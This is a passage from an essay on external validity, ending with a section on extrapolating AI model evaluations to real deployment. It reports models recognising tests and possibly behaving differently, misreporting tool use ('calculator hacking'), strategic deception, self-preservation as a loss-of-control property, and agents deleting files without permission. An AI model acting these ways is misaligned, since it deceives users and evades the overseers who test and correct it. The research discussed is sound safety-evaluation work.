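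On Mitchell's fitted lines, a laboratory effect of 0.4 predicts a field effect of about 0.30 in social psychology and 0.35 in industrial–organisational psychology. These predictions are similar, which the correlations don't show, but the one for social psychology is much more likely to be badly wrong.

Economists have had a similar argument about laboratory games that measure generosity. In 2007 Steven Levitt and John List gave several reasons to expect people to behave differently outside the laboratory. Players know that someone is studying them, they usually play for small stakes, the people who volunteer may be unusual, and the experimenter limits what players can do. Colin Camerer replied that results have mostly agreed when researchers matched a laboratory task closely to a field setting. He added that many experiments test a general theory and aren't meant to resemble any particular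 setting. Both sides could be right, because close matching removes many of the differences that Levitt and List worry about. Camerer's comparisons suggest laboratories aren't especially misleading, but they don't show that an unmatched experiment is a good guide to a particular workplace or school.

### From one place to another

The school board is more interested in whether programmes that worked in one place work in another. Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, studied this for development programmes such as cash transfers, deworming and microfinance. She used results that AidGrade, a non-profit she founded, had collected from 635 evaluations of 20 types of programme.

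The results varied widely. According to Collins's summary in *Generalisability*, someone who used one study to predict the result of a similar study elsewhere would get the sign right 61 per cent of the time for the median combination of programme and outcome, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. A simple prediction of the effect's size would typically be wrong by 249 per cent. Vivalt's 2019 slides on the same research gave 67 per cent and 215 per cent, so the exact numbers depend on the analysis, but predictions were poor in both.

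Vivalt bases these calculations on a standard model of how results vary:

Yᵢ = μ + ηᵢ + εᵢ

Here Yᵢ is the estimate from study i, μ is the average true effect across settings, ηᵢ is the difference between the true effect in study i's setting and μ, and εᵢ is sampling error. τ is the standard deviation of ηᵢ. In a post about the paper, Vivalt argues that τ² is the right measure of generalisability because it excludes sampling error, which would make results differ even if the true effects were all the same.

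Suppose tutoring raises scores by 3 points on average across cities, and the true effects are normally distributed with standard deviation τ. Tutoring then raises average scores in 98 per cent of cities if τ is 1.5, 84 per cent if τ is 3, and only 69 per cent if τ is 6. Even a perfect estimate of the effect in one city would reveal very little about τ. Vivalt found a correlation of 0.54 between τ² and the average variation within studies, but the relationship was much noisier for single studies. A department with one trial therefore can't reliably use the variation within it to work out how widely the result applies.

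In her slides, Vivalt attributes only 9 per cent of the observed variation to sampling error, so larger trials wouldn't have made the development results agree much better. Most of the rest reflects differences between settings, between the people treated, or between programmes with the same name.

However, for three combinations of programme and outcome, one could correctly predict the sign of the effect in a similar study at least 90 per cent of the time: bed nets and malaria, conditional cash transfers and school enrolment, and text-message reminders and attendance. For microfinance and financial literacy training, predictions were only slightly better than a coin toss for most outcomes. Officials can therefore be more confident about the direction of the effect for bed nets than for microfinance, even before they study local conditions.

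Both of Vivalt's measures can also make predictions look worse than they are when a programme has very little effect. If a programme raises incomes by 0.1 per cent in one country and lowers them by 0.1 per cent in another, the prediction of the sign is wrong, but the mistake hardly matters. An error of 2 points is 200 per cent of a 1-point effect but 20 per cent of a 10-point effect. A forum discussion, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt's results show 'evidence-based' development isn't all it's cut out to be?*, reports that the economist Rachel Glennerster considers generalisability much less of a problem than Vivalt does and isn't convinced by how she measures it.

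The figures also apply to predictions based only on the type of programme and the outcome. Vivalt found that accounting for studies' characteristics reduces the unexplained variation, although it is hard to say by how much. In her slides, she chose the single characteristic that best fitted each set of results. This reduced τ² by about two thirds for the effect of deworming on children's weight, but there were only nine studies, and with so few a characteristic can easily fit by chance. For cash transfers and enrolment, with 36 studies, τ² fell by about a fifth.

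A finding may fail to hold elsewhere because the original result was wrong, which is not a failure of external validity. In 2018 a project called Many Labs 2 repeated 28 psychological findings with samples from dozens of countries. About half of the findings did not replicate, but most effects varied fairly little between samples. When a finding failed, it usually failed nearly everywhere, which suggests that the original result was wrong or exaggerated rather than specific to its original setting. The contrast with Vivalt's results may be partly due to the treatments. Many Labs 2 gave participants standard materials, whereas two microfinance programmes can differ in interest rates, who gets the loans and much else.

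### The first places to try a programme

Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied a treatment that hardly varied. The company Opower sends households reports that compare their energy use with their neighbours' and suggest ways to save. By February 2013 it had started 111 randomised trials with 58 American electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households.

Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average effect in the next 101. He adjusted for household characteristics that moderated the effect, once by reweighting and once with a linear equation. The predictions were still too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points. The average saving across all 111 trials was 1.31 per cent, so the error was roughly a third to a half of the effect. In a nationwide programme, it would amount to electricity worth 560 to 920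 million dollars.

Allcott found several reasons why the early sites did better:

- Companies in richer and more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded to it more strongly.
- Many companies started with the households that used the most energy, which had more to save, and included others later.
- For-profit companies tended to join later. Their customers saved less, perhaps because they paid less attention to information from the company.

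These choices were sensible, because an electricity company with a limited budget should start with the customers who will save the most. But predictions of the remaining customers' savings based on these results will be too high. Allcott calls this site selection bias, which arises when the places that adopt or evaluate a programme respond to it systematically more or less than the places where someone wants to apply the results.

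More trials don't necessarily correct the bias. Suppose that tutoring adds 6 points in well-run cities and 2 points in others, that there are equally many of each, and that well-run cities are four times as likely to hold a trial. The average effect across all cities is 4 points, but the average across trials is

(4 × 6 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 5.2.

A hundred trials would estimate the 5.2 very precisely. Researchers could correct the estimate if they knew which cities were well run, but there may be no data on that. Allcott suspects that such unobserved differences affected the Opower trials too, so even 111 trials may not be enough for an unbiased national prediction.

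In the same data, the direction of the effect carried over, although its size did not. All 111 trials found savings, ranging from 0.50 to 2.63 per cent, so an official who concluded from the first ten trials that the reports would reduce energy use elsewhere would have been right every time.

Site selection may be a problem in other fields too. Allcott compared microfinance institutions that had taken part in randomised trials with the others in a global database of 1,903. About 2 per cent had taken part, and these differed from the rest on six of eight characteristics, including being older and larger and making smaller loans. American hospitals that host clinical trials are also larger, perform more operations and offer more advanced technology than other hospitals.

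In the 1990s, two large trials of carotid artery surgery admitted only surgeons and hospitals with experience of the operation and low death rates. After the trials found the surgery relatively effective, the number of operations nearly doubled. Wennberg and colleagues reported in 1998 that death rates were significantly higher in hospitals outside the trials, and that drugs might have been better for some patients there. The skill of the surgeons mattered too, so choosing patients like those in the trials would not have been enough to reproduce their results.

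Site selection can also make a programme look worse than it is. An organisation that likes to test new ideas may already run many good programmes, so one more adds little. In the tutoring example, the first city's schools might be so good that they left less for tutoring to correct than in the second city. Whether the second city should expect a smaller or larger gain depends on why the first city held a trial.

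Allcott does not think this is a reason to give up on trials. In the Opower data, trials at other sites still predicted the effect at a given site better than non-experimental estimates from that site did. Reiss holds that extrapolation is worthwhile only if it is more reliable than studying the target directly, as it apparently was in this case.

### From a trial to a full-scale programme

A government that adopts a successful programme usually runs it with different staff and for many more people. California's class-size policy showed how a shortage of teachers can then reduce the benefit. A Kenyan experiment with teachers on short-term contracts tested more directly whether it matters who runs a programme. Tessa Bold and colleagues reported in 2013 that test scores rose in schools where an international charity ran the scheme, but not where the government did. Both versions ran in the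 same country at the same time, so the difference is hard to attribute to national culture or economic change. Bold and colleagues attributed it to implementation problems and political resistance as the scheme expanded.

Vivalt found a similar pattern in a larger data set. Larger studies found smaller effects, and programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by charities or academics, even after she accounted for sample size. She was comparing different programmes, and governments may take on harder cases, but together with the Kenyan experiment her results suggest that officials should usually expect smaller effects than a charity's trial found. The second city's board should ask who ran the tutoring in the first city and whether anyone similar would run it in its own schools.

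Research on nudges shows that a drop in the measured effect can have a different cause. A nudge is a small change to how people face a choice, such as a reminder or a reworded letter. DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared nudges reported in academic journals with those in 126 randomised trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test such changes for government bodies. On average, the nudges in journals raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, and those in the nudge units' trials raised it by 1.4 points.

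DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70 per cent of the 7.3-point gap, or about 5.1 points. Differences in the nudges themselves, such as their topics, account for most of the remaining 2.2 points. The gap is therefore not good evidence that nudges work much less well outside universities.

A calculation shows how selective publication can have such a large effect. Suppose every nudge truly raises the share by 1.4 points, but researchers run small trials with a standard error of 3 points and journals publish only those with significant gains. The estimated gain then has to be at least 5.9 points, which about 7 per cent of trials will reach by luck. The average published gain would be 7.2 points, about five times the true gain. If the trials were large enough to have a standard error of 0.5 points, the average published gain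 would be about 1.6 points.

In this example the nudges have the same effect everywhere, and only the published estimates are wrong. A government that read about a 7.2-point effect and got 1.4 would be wrong to blame its staff or citizens. The Opower reports differ because the early estimates were correct for the early sites, and the later sites really did save less. When a result shrinks on repetition, researchers have to find out which of these happened, since more careful statistics would fix inflated estimates but accounting for a real difference in effects requires knowing how the places differ.

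### From animals to people

How often animal results carry over to people depends heavily on the measure used. In a 2024 review of 122 articles on 367 treatments for 54 diseases, Ineichen and colleagues found that about half of the treatments tested in animals were later tested in people, and only 5 per cent gained regulatory approval. But they also found 86 per cent agreement between positive results in animals and in people.

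The figures are compatible because they cover different sets of treatments. Researchers can drop a treatment for many reasons besides failure in people, including cost, side effects and a better competitor, so the 5 per cent understates how often animals and people respond alike. The 86 per cent may overstate it, because it covers only treatments tried in people, and researchers presumably chose the most promising ones. Selective publication could inflate that figure further. Neither figure is the probability that a drug that has just worked in mice will work in people.

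### Choosing a reference class

Anyone who uses such a record treats a new case as a member of a group of past cases, called a reference class. But every case belongs to many groups, and their records can differ.

Suppose an industrial–organisational psychologist has a new laboratory finding about leadership. In Mitchell's data, the correlation between laboratory and field effects is 0.71 overall. It is 0.82 for meta-analyses by industrial–organisational psychologists, which is a reason for more confidence in the finding, but only 0.63 for their meta-analyses about leadership. For social psychologists, the correlation is lower overall, at 0.53, but much higher for leadership, at 0.93.

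The narrowest class isn't necessarily the best. The 0.63 is based on only ten pairs, so by the usual approximation its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.9. The 0.93 is based on seven. The apparent difference between the two fields on leadership could be due to chance, and the psychologist needs a reason beyond the numbers for choosing one class over another. Mitchell warns against assuming that an overall correlation represents all the laboratory research in a field.

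J-PAL's *The Generalizability Puzzle* (2017), slides from a research network that promotes randomised trials, raises the same problem with a programme in rural Rajasthan. The charity Seva Mandir held reliable monthly vaccination camps and gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each vaccination and a set of plates once their child was fully vaccinated. A government in West Africa deciding whether to try something similar would have had only one such trial to go on, run by a charity in South Asia, and lentils are not a staple in West Africa.

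Officials who classify the programme as "lentils for vaccinations" have only one case to draw on, but if they classify it as "rewards for parents who use a service for their children", they can also draw on conditional cash transfers, which Vivalt found unusually reliable for school enrolment. The second class is useful only if the lentils worked as a reward and West Africa has the support factors for such rewards, including willing parents and staffed clinics. Officials therefore have to know something about why the programme worked and about the region before they can choose a class.

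Breza, Chandrasekhar and Viviano (2025) propose a method that uses data to sort people and their environments into "archetypes", groups whose effects can be generalised to others. It also identifies contexts where effects don't generalise and researchers should collect more evidence. This improves on applying one average to everyone, because the method can leave a case unclassified. But archetypes, like latent classes, can miss a relevant feature that nobody recorded.

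Slough and Tyson go further, arguing that without a common mechanism it is unclear why an estimate from one setting should provide any information about another. They say this applies to all empirical studies, not only experiments. Taken literally, the claim seems too strong. An employer who knew only that 97 per cent of industrial–organisational effects kept their sign in the field would have some reason to trust the sign of the next one, even without knowing the mechanism. But the employer would lose that reason on learning that the new finding differed from the others in a way that mattered, and people often need to know the mechanism to judge which differences matter.

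For the school board, the obvious reference class would be tutoring programmes that other cities have copied from a successful trial. A good record of these, if one existed, would probably consist mostly of cities that were keen on tutoring and able to staff it. The second city has trouble hiring teachers, so the board should give more weight to cities that struggled to find tutors, including any that gave up before they had results to report.

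## From evaluations of AI systems to their behaviour in use

A company about to release an AI model has a problem much like the school board's. It has tested the model and wants to know what the model will do when millions of people use it. The study system is the model in a test set-up, where researchers choose the prompts and often simulate the tools, and nobody relies on the answers. The target is the same model in use, with real users, working tools, safeguards that block some requests and answers, and later updates that can change any of these.

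The AI systems discussed here are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce text and can also operate software. In some ways, extrapolating from tests of them is easier than extrapolating from rats to people. The product can contain an exact copy of the model that was tested, so there are no evolved differences between the two. Researchers can run a copy thousands of times from the same starting point, changing one word at a time. After release, the company can often record what the model does.

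Extrapolating from evaluations of an AI system to its use is in some ways harder than extrapolating from animal experiments. A language model, unlike a rat, can sometimes work out that it is in an experiment. Users discover what a new model is good at and start asking it for different things, and some of them search for requests that make it misbehave. The developer may also replace the model within months.

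Many AI evaluations aren't experiments like the tutoring trial, either, because they have no control group. Before anyone can extrapolate from a score of 80 per cent on a test, they have to connect it to a causal claim, for example that replacing the old model with the new one would make some error less common, or that access to the model would let people do something they couldn't do before.

### Applying validity theory to AI tests

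Some researchers have begun to examine such claims using psychologists' types of validity. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) give the example of an AI system that solves problems from the International Math Olympiad, a competition for school students. Someone might conclude that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim concerns something researchers can measure directly, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a criterion. The claim about reasoning concerns a construct, and the Olympiad result is much weaker evidence for it because human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

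They therefore recommend stating the claim before judging the test. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing models) may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support a narrower claim. The claim also determines which kinds of validity need attention. Besides construct and external validity, they consider whether the test covers all relevant cases, whether its scores predict an accepted measure, and what happens when people act on the results. The last question has legal importance in the EU, whose AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

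*Position*, a 2025 conference paper, treats the evaluation of generative AI as a measurement problem like those social scientists face. It separates debates about what a concept means from debates about how to measure it, so that people with different expertise can join the debates about meaning. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review of 52 studies that recommend evaluation practices, identifies construct validity as a key challenge, but according to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), it has received little attention in practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds other versions of the AI system to the usual list of things a finding may not generalise to.

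Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, applied Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to 19 studies of eight properties, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, that might lead developers to lose the ability to predict or steer a system. Three of the authors independently rated each study's construct validity, coverage and external validity, and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study received a high rating for external validity. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence, a term that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control.

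The ratings depend a good deal on judgment. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as weakly implausible. Stricter scoring would have made it highly implausible, and more generous scoring could have made it weakly plausible. The studies also covered only models available up to mid-2025.

### When the test is broken

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of programming tasks taken from the history of real software projects. A model receives a description of a feature, writes the code, and passes if the code satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI began recommending the benchmark in February 2026, when it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) about an older benchmark, and withdrew the recommendation in July.

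OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit that led OpenAI to change its view. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Researchers using AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, then judged 200 of these to be broken. Human software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is broken. Some hidden tests require details that the task description omits, so they reject good code. Others barely check the feature and accept incomplete code. Some descriptions leave out requirements or point towards the wrong behaviour.

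Some of these flaws, such as overly strict tests, make a model look worse at programming than it is, while others, such as lenient tests, make it look better. The best score rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, or from about 170 tasks to about 587. If 219 tasks are broken, 512 are sound. The later model then passed at least 587 − 219 = 368 of the sound tasks, so its score on them is between 72 and 100 per cent. The earlier model passed at most 170 of them, or 33 per cent.

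The improvement on sound tasks was therefore large, even though the final score is hard to interpret. This conclusion assumes that the audit found all the broken tasks, but nobody examined the 445 unflagged ones as closely. Models may also have seen solutions during training, which was a problem with the older benchmark.

Even without the broken tasks, the benchmark might not measure software engineering ability. OpenAI points out that the original descriptions came from projects in which programmers discussed a change at length before accepting it. A model that writes correct code from a complete description may still be bad at finding out what a colleague wants.

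### From a capable model to a capable user

A model may also perform well alone without helping the people who use it. Language models outperform experts on some biology benchmarks, which has raised concerns that they could help novices acquire dangerous laboratory skills. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

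In a randomised trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks working on five tasks that modelled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading language models without the safety filters that normally screen answers. The main outcome was completing three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

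The trial by Hong and colleagues is weak evidence that the language models made no difference. The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If three more people with language models had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.4. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without the models and 40.4 per cent with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

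Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with language models got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69 per cent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though this difference could be due to chance. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

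They suggest several reasons why the benchmarks might have indicated a larger benefit than the study found. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and can tell when an answer is wrong, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or whether to trust the reply. In a task that involved designing DNA, the models often gave incorrect sequences and materials. Two in five people with access never uploaded a picture to the model, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. However, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so it is doubtful that more use alone would have closed the gap.

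The benchmark also differs from the trial in that it tests whether a model can produce the right answer, while the trial compares people who have the model with people who have the rest of the internet but not the model. If people can already find the same information by searching, even an excellent model can add little.

The trial is itself a study system. It left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it didn't require participants to combine the tasks into a complete project. It used models from mid-2025, and later models or users with more practice might do better. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that current models could enable. A government worried about experts would also learn little from it, since all the participants were novices.

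### From more code to more software

A model may help its users without improving the outcome someone cares about. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI coding tool with a similarly active one in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows their estimates for developers who adopted all three generations of tools: automatic completion, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

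| Measure | Multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Judging the tools by lines of code would greatly overestimate how much they increase software output. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks, because people still have to review code and decide what to publish. In their model, output at each stage depends on the work from the previous stage and on human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that no amount of one could make up for a lack of the other.

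A simplified version of such a stage shows why the gains shrink. Let A be the amount of code that arrives and H the human effort to deal with it, both starting at 1 and given equal weight (the weights are invented). With an elasticity of 0.25,

output = (½·A⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26.

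Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had grown overall but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

This was not a randomised trial, and developers who adopt a tool may be about to become busier anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked that adopters and their matches had followed similar trends beforehand, and that tools without AI didn't show the same pattern. A count of releases also doesn't measure improvements within each release. But the differences between the rows are so large that these problems seem unlikely to explain all of them.

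The share of code that AI writes can be just as misleading. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29 per cent of Python functions in the United States, but that the spread of AI coding tools raised online code contributions by only 3.6 per cent. Without AI, programmers would have written much of that code themselves.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it is a form of reactivity. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured it in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They gave a separate copy of the model complete records of conversations and asked whether each one came from a test or from ordinary use. The copy labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the records in every category of conventional test as tests, but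 it labelled only about 5 per cent of real conversations that way.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of cases when it detects no sign of a test, and never when it detects one. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of tests and misclassifies 5 per cent of real conversations as tests, it will misbehave in 0.02 per cent of tests and 1.9 per cent of real conversations, a rate 95 times as high.

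That is a worst case, because the copy of the model had the task of looking for signs of a test. It relied largely on obvious ones, such as exam-style questions, and a model can recognise a maths exam and still give the answer it would give anyone else. Awareness of a test distorts the result only if it changes the behaviour being measured. The same is true of tutored children who know that researchers are watching.

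Williams and colleagues therefore also examined the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In tests designed to reveal deception or cheating, the chain of thought explicitly mentioned that the model might be in such a test in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations. A broader category, reasoning about how someone might be checking or scoring the model, appeared in 62 to 76 per cent of these tests and 0.12 per cent of real conversations. According to an automated monitor, such reasoning also affected the model's decisions more often in these tests than in replayed real conversations.

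These results don't necessarily conflict with Uuk and colleagues' verdict that situational awareness is weakly implausible. The studies they reviewed involved older models and often tested models on facts about themselves, which they could have memorised. Recognising the format of a test is a narrower ability, but it matters most for extrapolating from tests because a model doesn't need to understand much about itself to behave differently when a prompt looks like an exam.

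### Replaying real conversations

Most tests contain an unusual mixture of requests, because researchers choose difficult ones. Suppose a model invents sources in 1 per cent of conversations about homework and 0.1 per cent of conversations about programming. A test with equal numbers of each would give a rate of 0.55 per cent. If 90 per cent of real conversations are about programming, the rate in use is 0.19 per cent. Reweighting the test results by topic corrects the difference, but it requires data on what people ask.

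Williams and colleagues have such data from ChatGPT. They pick user messages at random from conversations with the previous model, keep each conversation up to and including that message, delete everything after it, and have the new model answer instead. An automated grader then looks for misbehaviour. In the notation of transport formulas, they estimate

P\*(misbehaviour) = Σ_h P(misbehaviour | new model, h) · P\*(h),

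where h is the conversation up to that point and P\*(h) is how common it is in real use. Random sampling takes care of the weights.

They applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For each of three models, they compared the predicted rates with the rates the same grader found after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When a rate changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. For the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, the method predicted 92 per cent of the directions correctly, compared with 54 per cent for the difficult prompts.

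However, simply assuming that every rate would stay the same from one version of a model to the next, a basic form of induction, worked about as well overall. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their method would beat this assumption. For GPT-5.4, the newest of the three models, their predictions were better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but not better on average. They were better for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, though nobody could have known beforehand which kinds those would be. The method seems most useful for noticing change, which is often what a company most wants to know before release.

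The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

To find out why such errors occurred, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations from after its release. This made the mixture of requests correct, so any remaining error had to come from how they generated the answers, including how well they had reproduced the tools. Problems in generating the answers caused most of the largest errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In a selection diagram, the important selection node would therefore point to the outcome, and reweighting can't correct for that.

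Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference, since corrected, between their system for generating answers and the one used in the product. A more basic difficulty is that a model working on software uses tools that depend on constantly changing files and services. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. At first, when a third model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. After they gave the simulator the original conversation, the matching version of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services, the figure rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

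Researchers outside the company don't have its records. Williams and colleagues were off by a factor of 2.44 on average when they used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Old public conversations are therefore a usable substitute for private data on ordinary chat, but they reveal little about how people use newer tools. The main analysis of the private data was also incomplete, as it left out business accounts and conversations with attached files.

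### Failures too rare to test for

Even representative tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each use, and researchers run 3,000 independent, representative tests without seeing a failure. The probability of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.001. The tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, ten million uses would produce about 10,000 failures.

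This is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. To rule out rates above one in a million, researchers would need about three million tests without a failure. They would also need to notice every failure, because the limit doubles if their grader misses half of them. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A replay of one million conversations would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including it.

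A language model's answers vary, so it can refuse the same request 999 times and give a harmful answer once. To get more information from each test, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request instead of only recording whether a single answer was harmful. They then look at how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases.

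Let p(n) be the probability of a harmful answer that only one request in n reaches or exceeds. Results about extreme values in statistics suggest that, for large n,

−log p(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that researchers estimate from the ten most dangerous requests in the test. Suppose −log p(n) is 10 for n = 100 and 5 for n = 1,000, so that it halves whenever n grows tenfold. It will then be 2.5 for n = 10,000 and 1.25 for n = 100,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.005, 0.7, 8 and 29 per cent. Researchers who tried each of 1,000 requests once would very probably see no harmful answer, but they could still predict that the worst of 100,000 requests would produce one more than a quarter of the time.

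In experiments with Anthropic's Claude models, Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the worst of up to 90,000 requests was to produce a harmful response. For requests about making dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

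A factor of ten is a wide margin, but we could learn even less about the worst of 90,000 requests from 1,000 pass-or-fail results. The method's main assumption is that the test requests and the later ones come from the same distribution. In these experiments they did, because a language model had written all of them. Real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users find new purposes for a model. The curve also describes requests that become gradually more dangerous. If a model misbehaved only after gaining access to a bank account, and no test request involved one, the ten most dangerous requests in the test would not reveal the problem.

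### Looking for markers inside the model

Comparative process tracing would compare what happens inside the model in tests and in use. The path from a request to a harm might run

request → internal processing → answer or action → safeguards → harm.

A model can affect things only through what it writes or does, so its answers and actions are a bottleneck. Someone following Steel's method would therefore compare answers and actions in evaluation with those in use, and ignore the steps before them. But before release there are no answers or actions from real use to compare, the same difficulty Khosrowi found with new programmes. A marker at the earlier, internal stage would be valuable if it revealed a tendency to misbehave before any misbehaviour occurred.

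Such a marker would have to be distinctive of that tendency. Written reasoning is the most accessible candidate. Williams and colleagues, whose graders used it to detect misbehaviour such as deceiving users about tools, think it still generally reveals a model's intent. They warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

A model's reasoning about being in a test is a good marker of an artificial situation, since it occurs hundreds of times as often in some tests as in real conversations. But it does not seem to distinguish models that would behave worse in real use from those that would behave equally well, because either kind might remark that a scenario looks artificial. If both kinds did so in 70 per cent of tests, the remark would provide no evidence about which kind researchers had.

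Uuk and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in research on strategic deception. A model that deceives in an experiment might be pursuing a goal, or it might be following a pattern suggested by the artificial prompt. This matters for extrapolation because a goal could lead the model to deceive in many situations, while a pattern that depends on the prompt may never appear in ordinary use. Trott raises a related worry that researchers who use language models as stand-ins for human minds have said little about which inferences they can reliably draw.

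Patterns of activity in the model's network are another candidate marker. To show that a pattern is distinctive, researchers would need to compare models that have the tendency with models that don't. They could train a model to deceive and look for a pattern that honest models lack. But they would then have to assume that deception that arises by accident produces the same pattern as deliberately trained deception, so the marker would itself depend on an extrapolation.

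### Tools, permissions and users

A tendency to misbehave does harm only under certain conditions, which are support factors in Cartwright's sense. Suppose tests show that a coding agent occasionally deletes files it shouldn't. A user will lose work only if she has given the agent permission to delete files and has no backup. Testing the agent alone doesn't measure how many users are in that position.

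Uuk and colleagues report that one earlier analysis of loss of control focused on permissions and the context of use because little was known about models' capabilities and tendencies. This focus is practical because a company can more easily decide which tools a model may use than find out what it would do in every situation. The company could release an agent with only the tools and permissions it had tested together, much as the designers of the spectrum auctions copied rules that had worked in the laboratory. It would then have to run another test for each new tool.

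Companies have less control over users. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the novices may have lacked a support factor, the ability to recognise a wrong answer. Patients or students who lack this ability would also benefit less from a model. The trial's participants used models without safety filters, so it provides no direct estimate of how much a product with filters would help them.

### Starting from the claim about use

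A company following Reiss would begin with a claim about the target, such as "this agent will delete files without permission in fewer than one in 10,000 sessions". It would then ask what it should expect to observe if the claim were true, and what else could explain those observations. Salaudeen and colleagues also advise stating the claim first, but they ask what a given test supports, whereas Reiss would also look for evidence that doesn't come from tests.

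Staged release can provide such evidence. Suppose the company gives the agent to a small group of users and finds no unauthorised deletion in the first 100,000 sessions. By the same reasoning as before, this rules out rates above about 0.003 per cent among such users, which is well below the claimed limit.

However, the good result has rival explanations. Early users may be unusually skilled, just as the first electricity customers to receive Opower's reports were unusually responsive, or they may have granted few permissions. The company's monitoring may also have missed some deletions. If it detects only one in five, the limit rises to 0.015 per cent, and the result no longer establishes the claim. The company could test its monitoring by staging some deletions, and could check whether later users grant more permissions than early ones.

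Incident records can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, but they rarely show how often a failure occurs. If a company receives 20 reports from its first million sessions and 30 from the next three million, the reported rate has halved. Even that rate could be misleading, since users may stop reporting a problem once they get used to it.

Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring and incident reporting after release, but don't think these measures are enough for the most severe kinds of loss of control. People might be unable to detect such an incident, trace it to its cause or recover from it. Reiss could rely on decades of data about smokers because researchers could still warn others after some people developed cancer. A company can't responsibly wait for similar data if a single failure would be catastrophic.

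### Would more realistic tests be enough?

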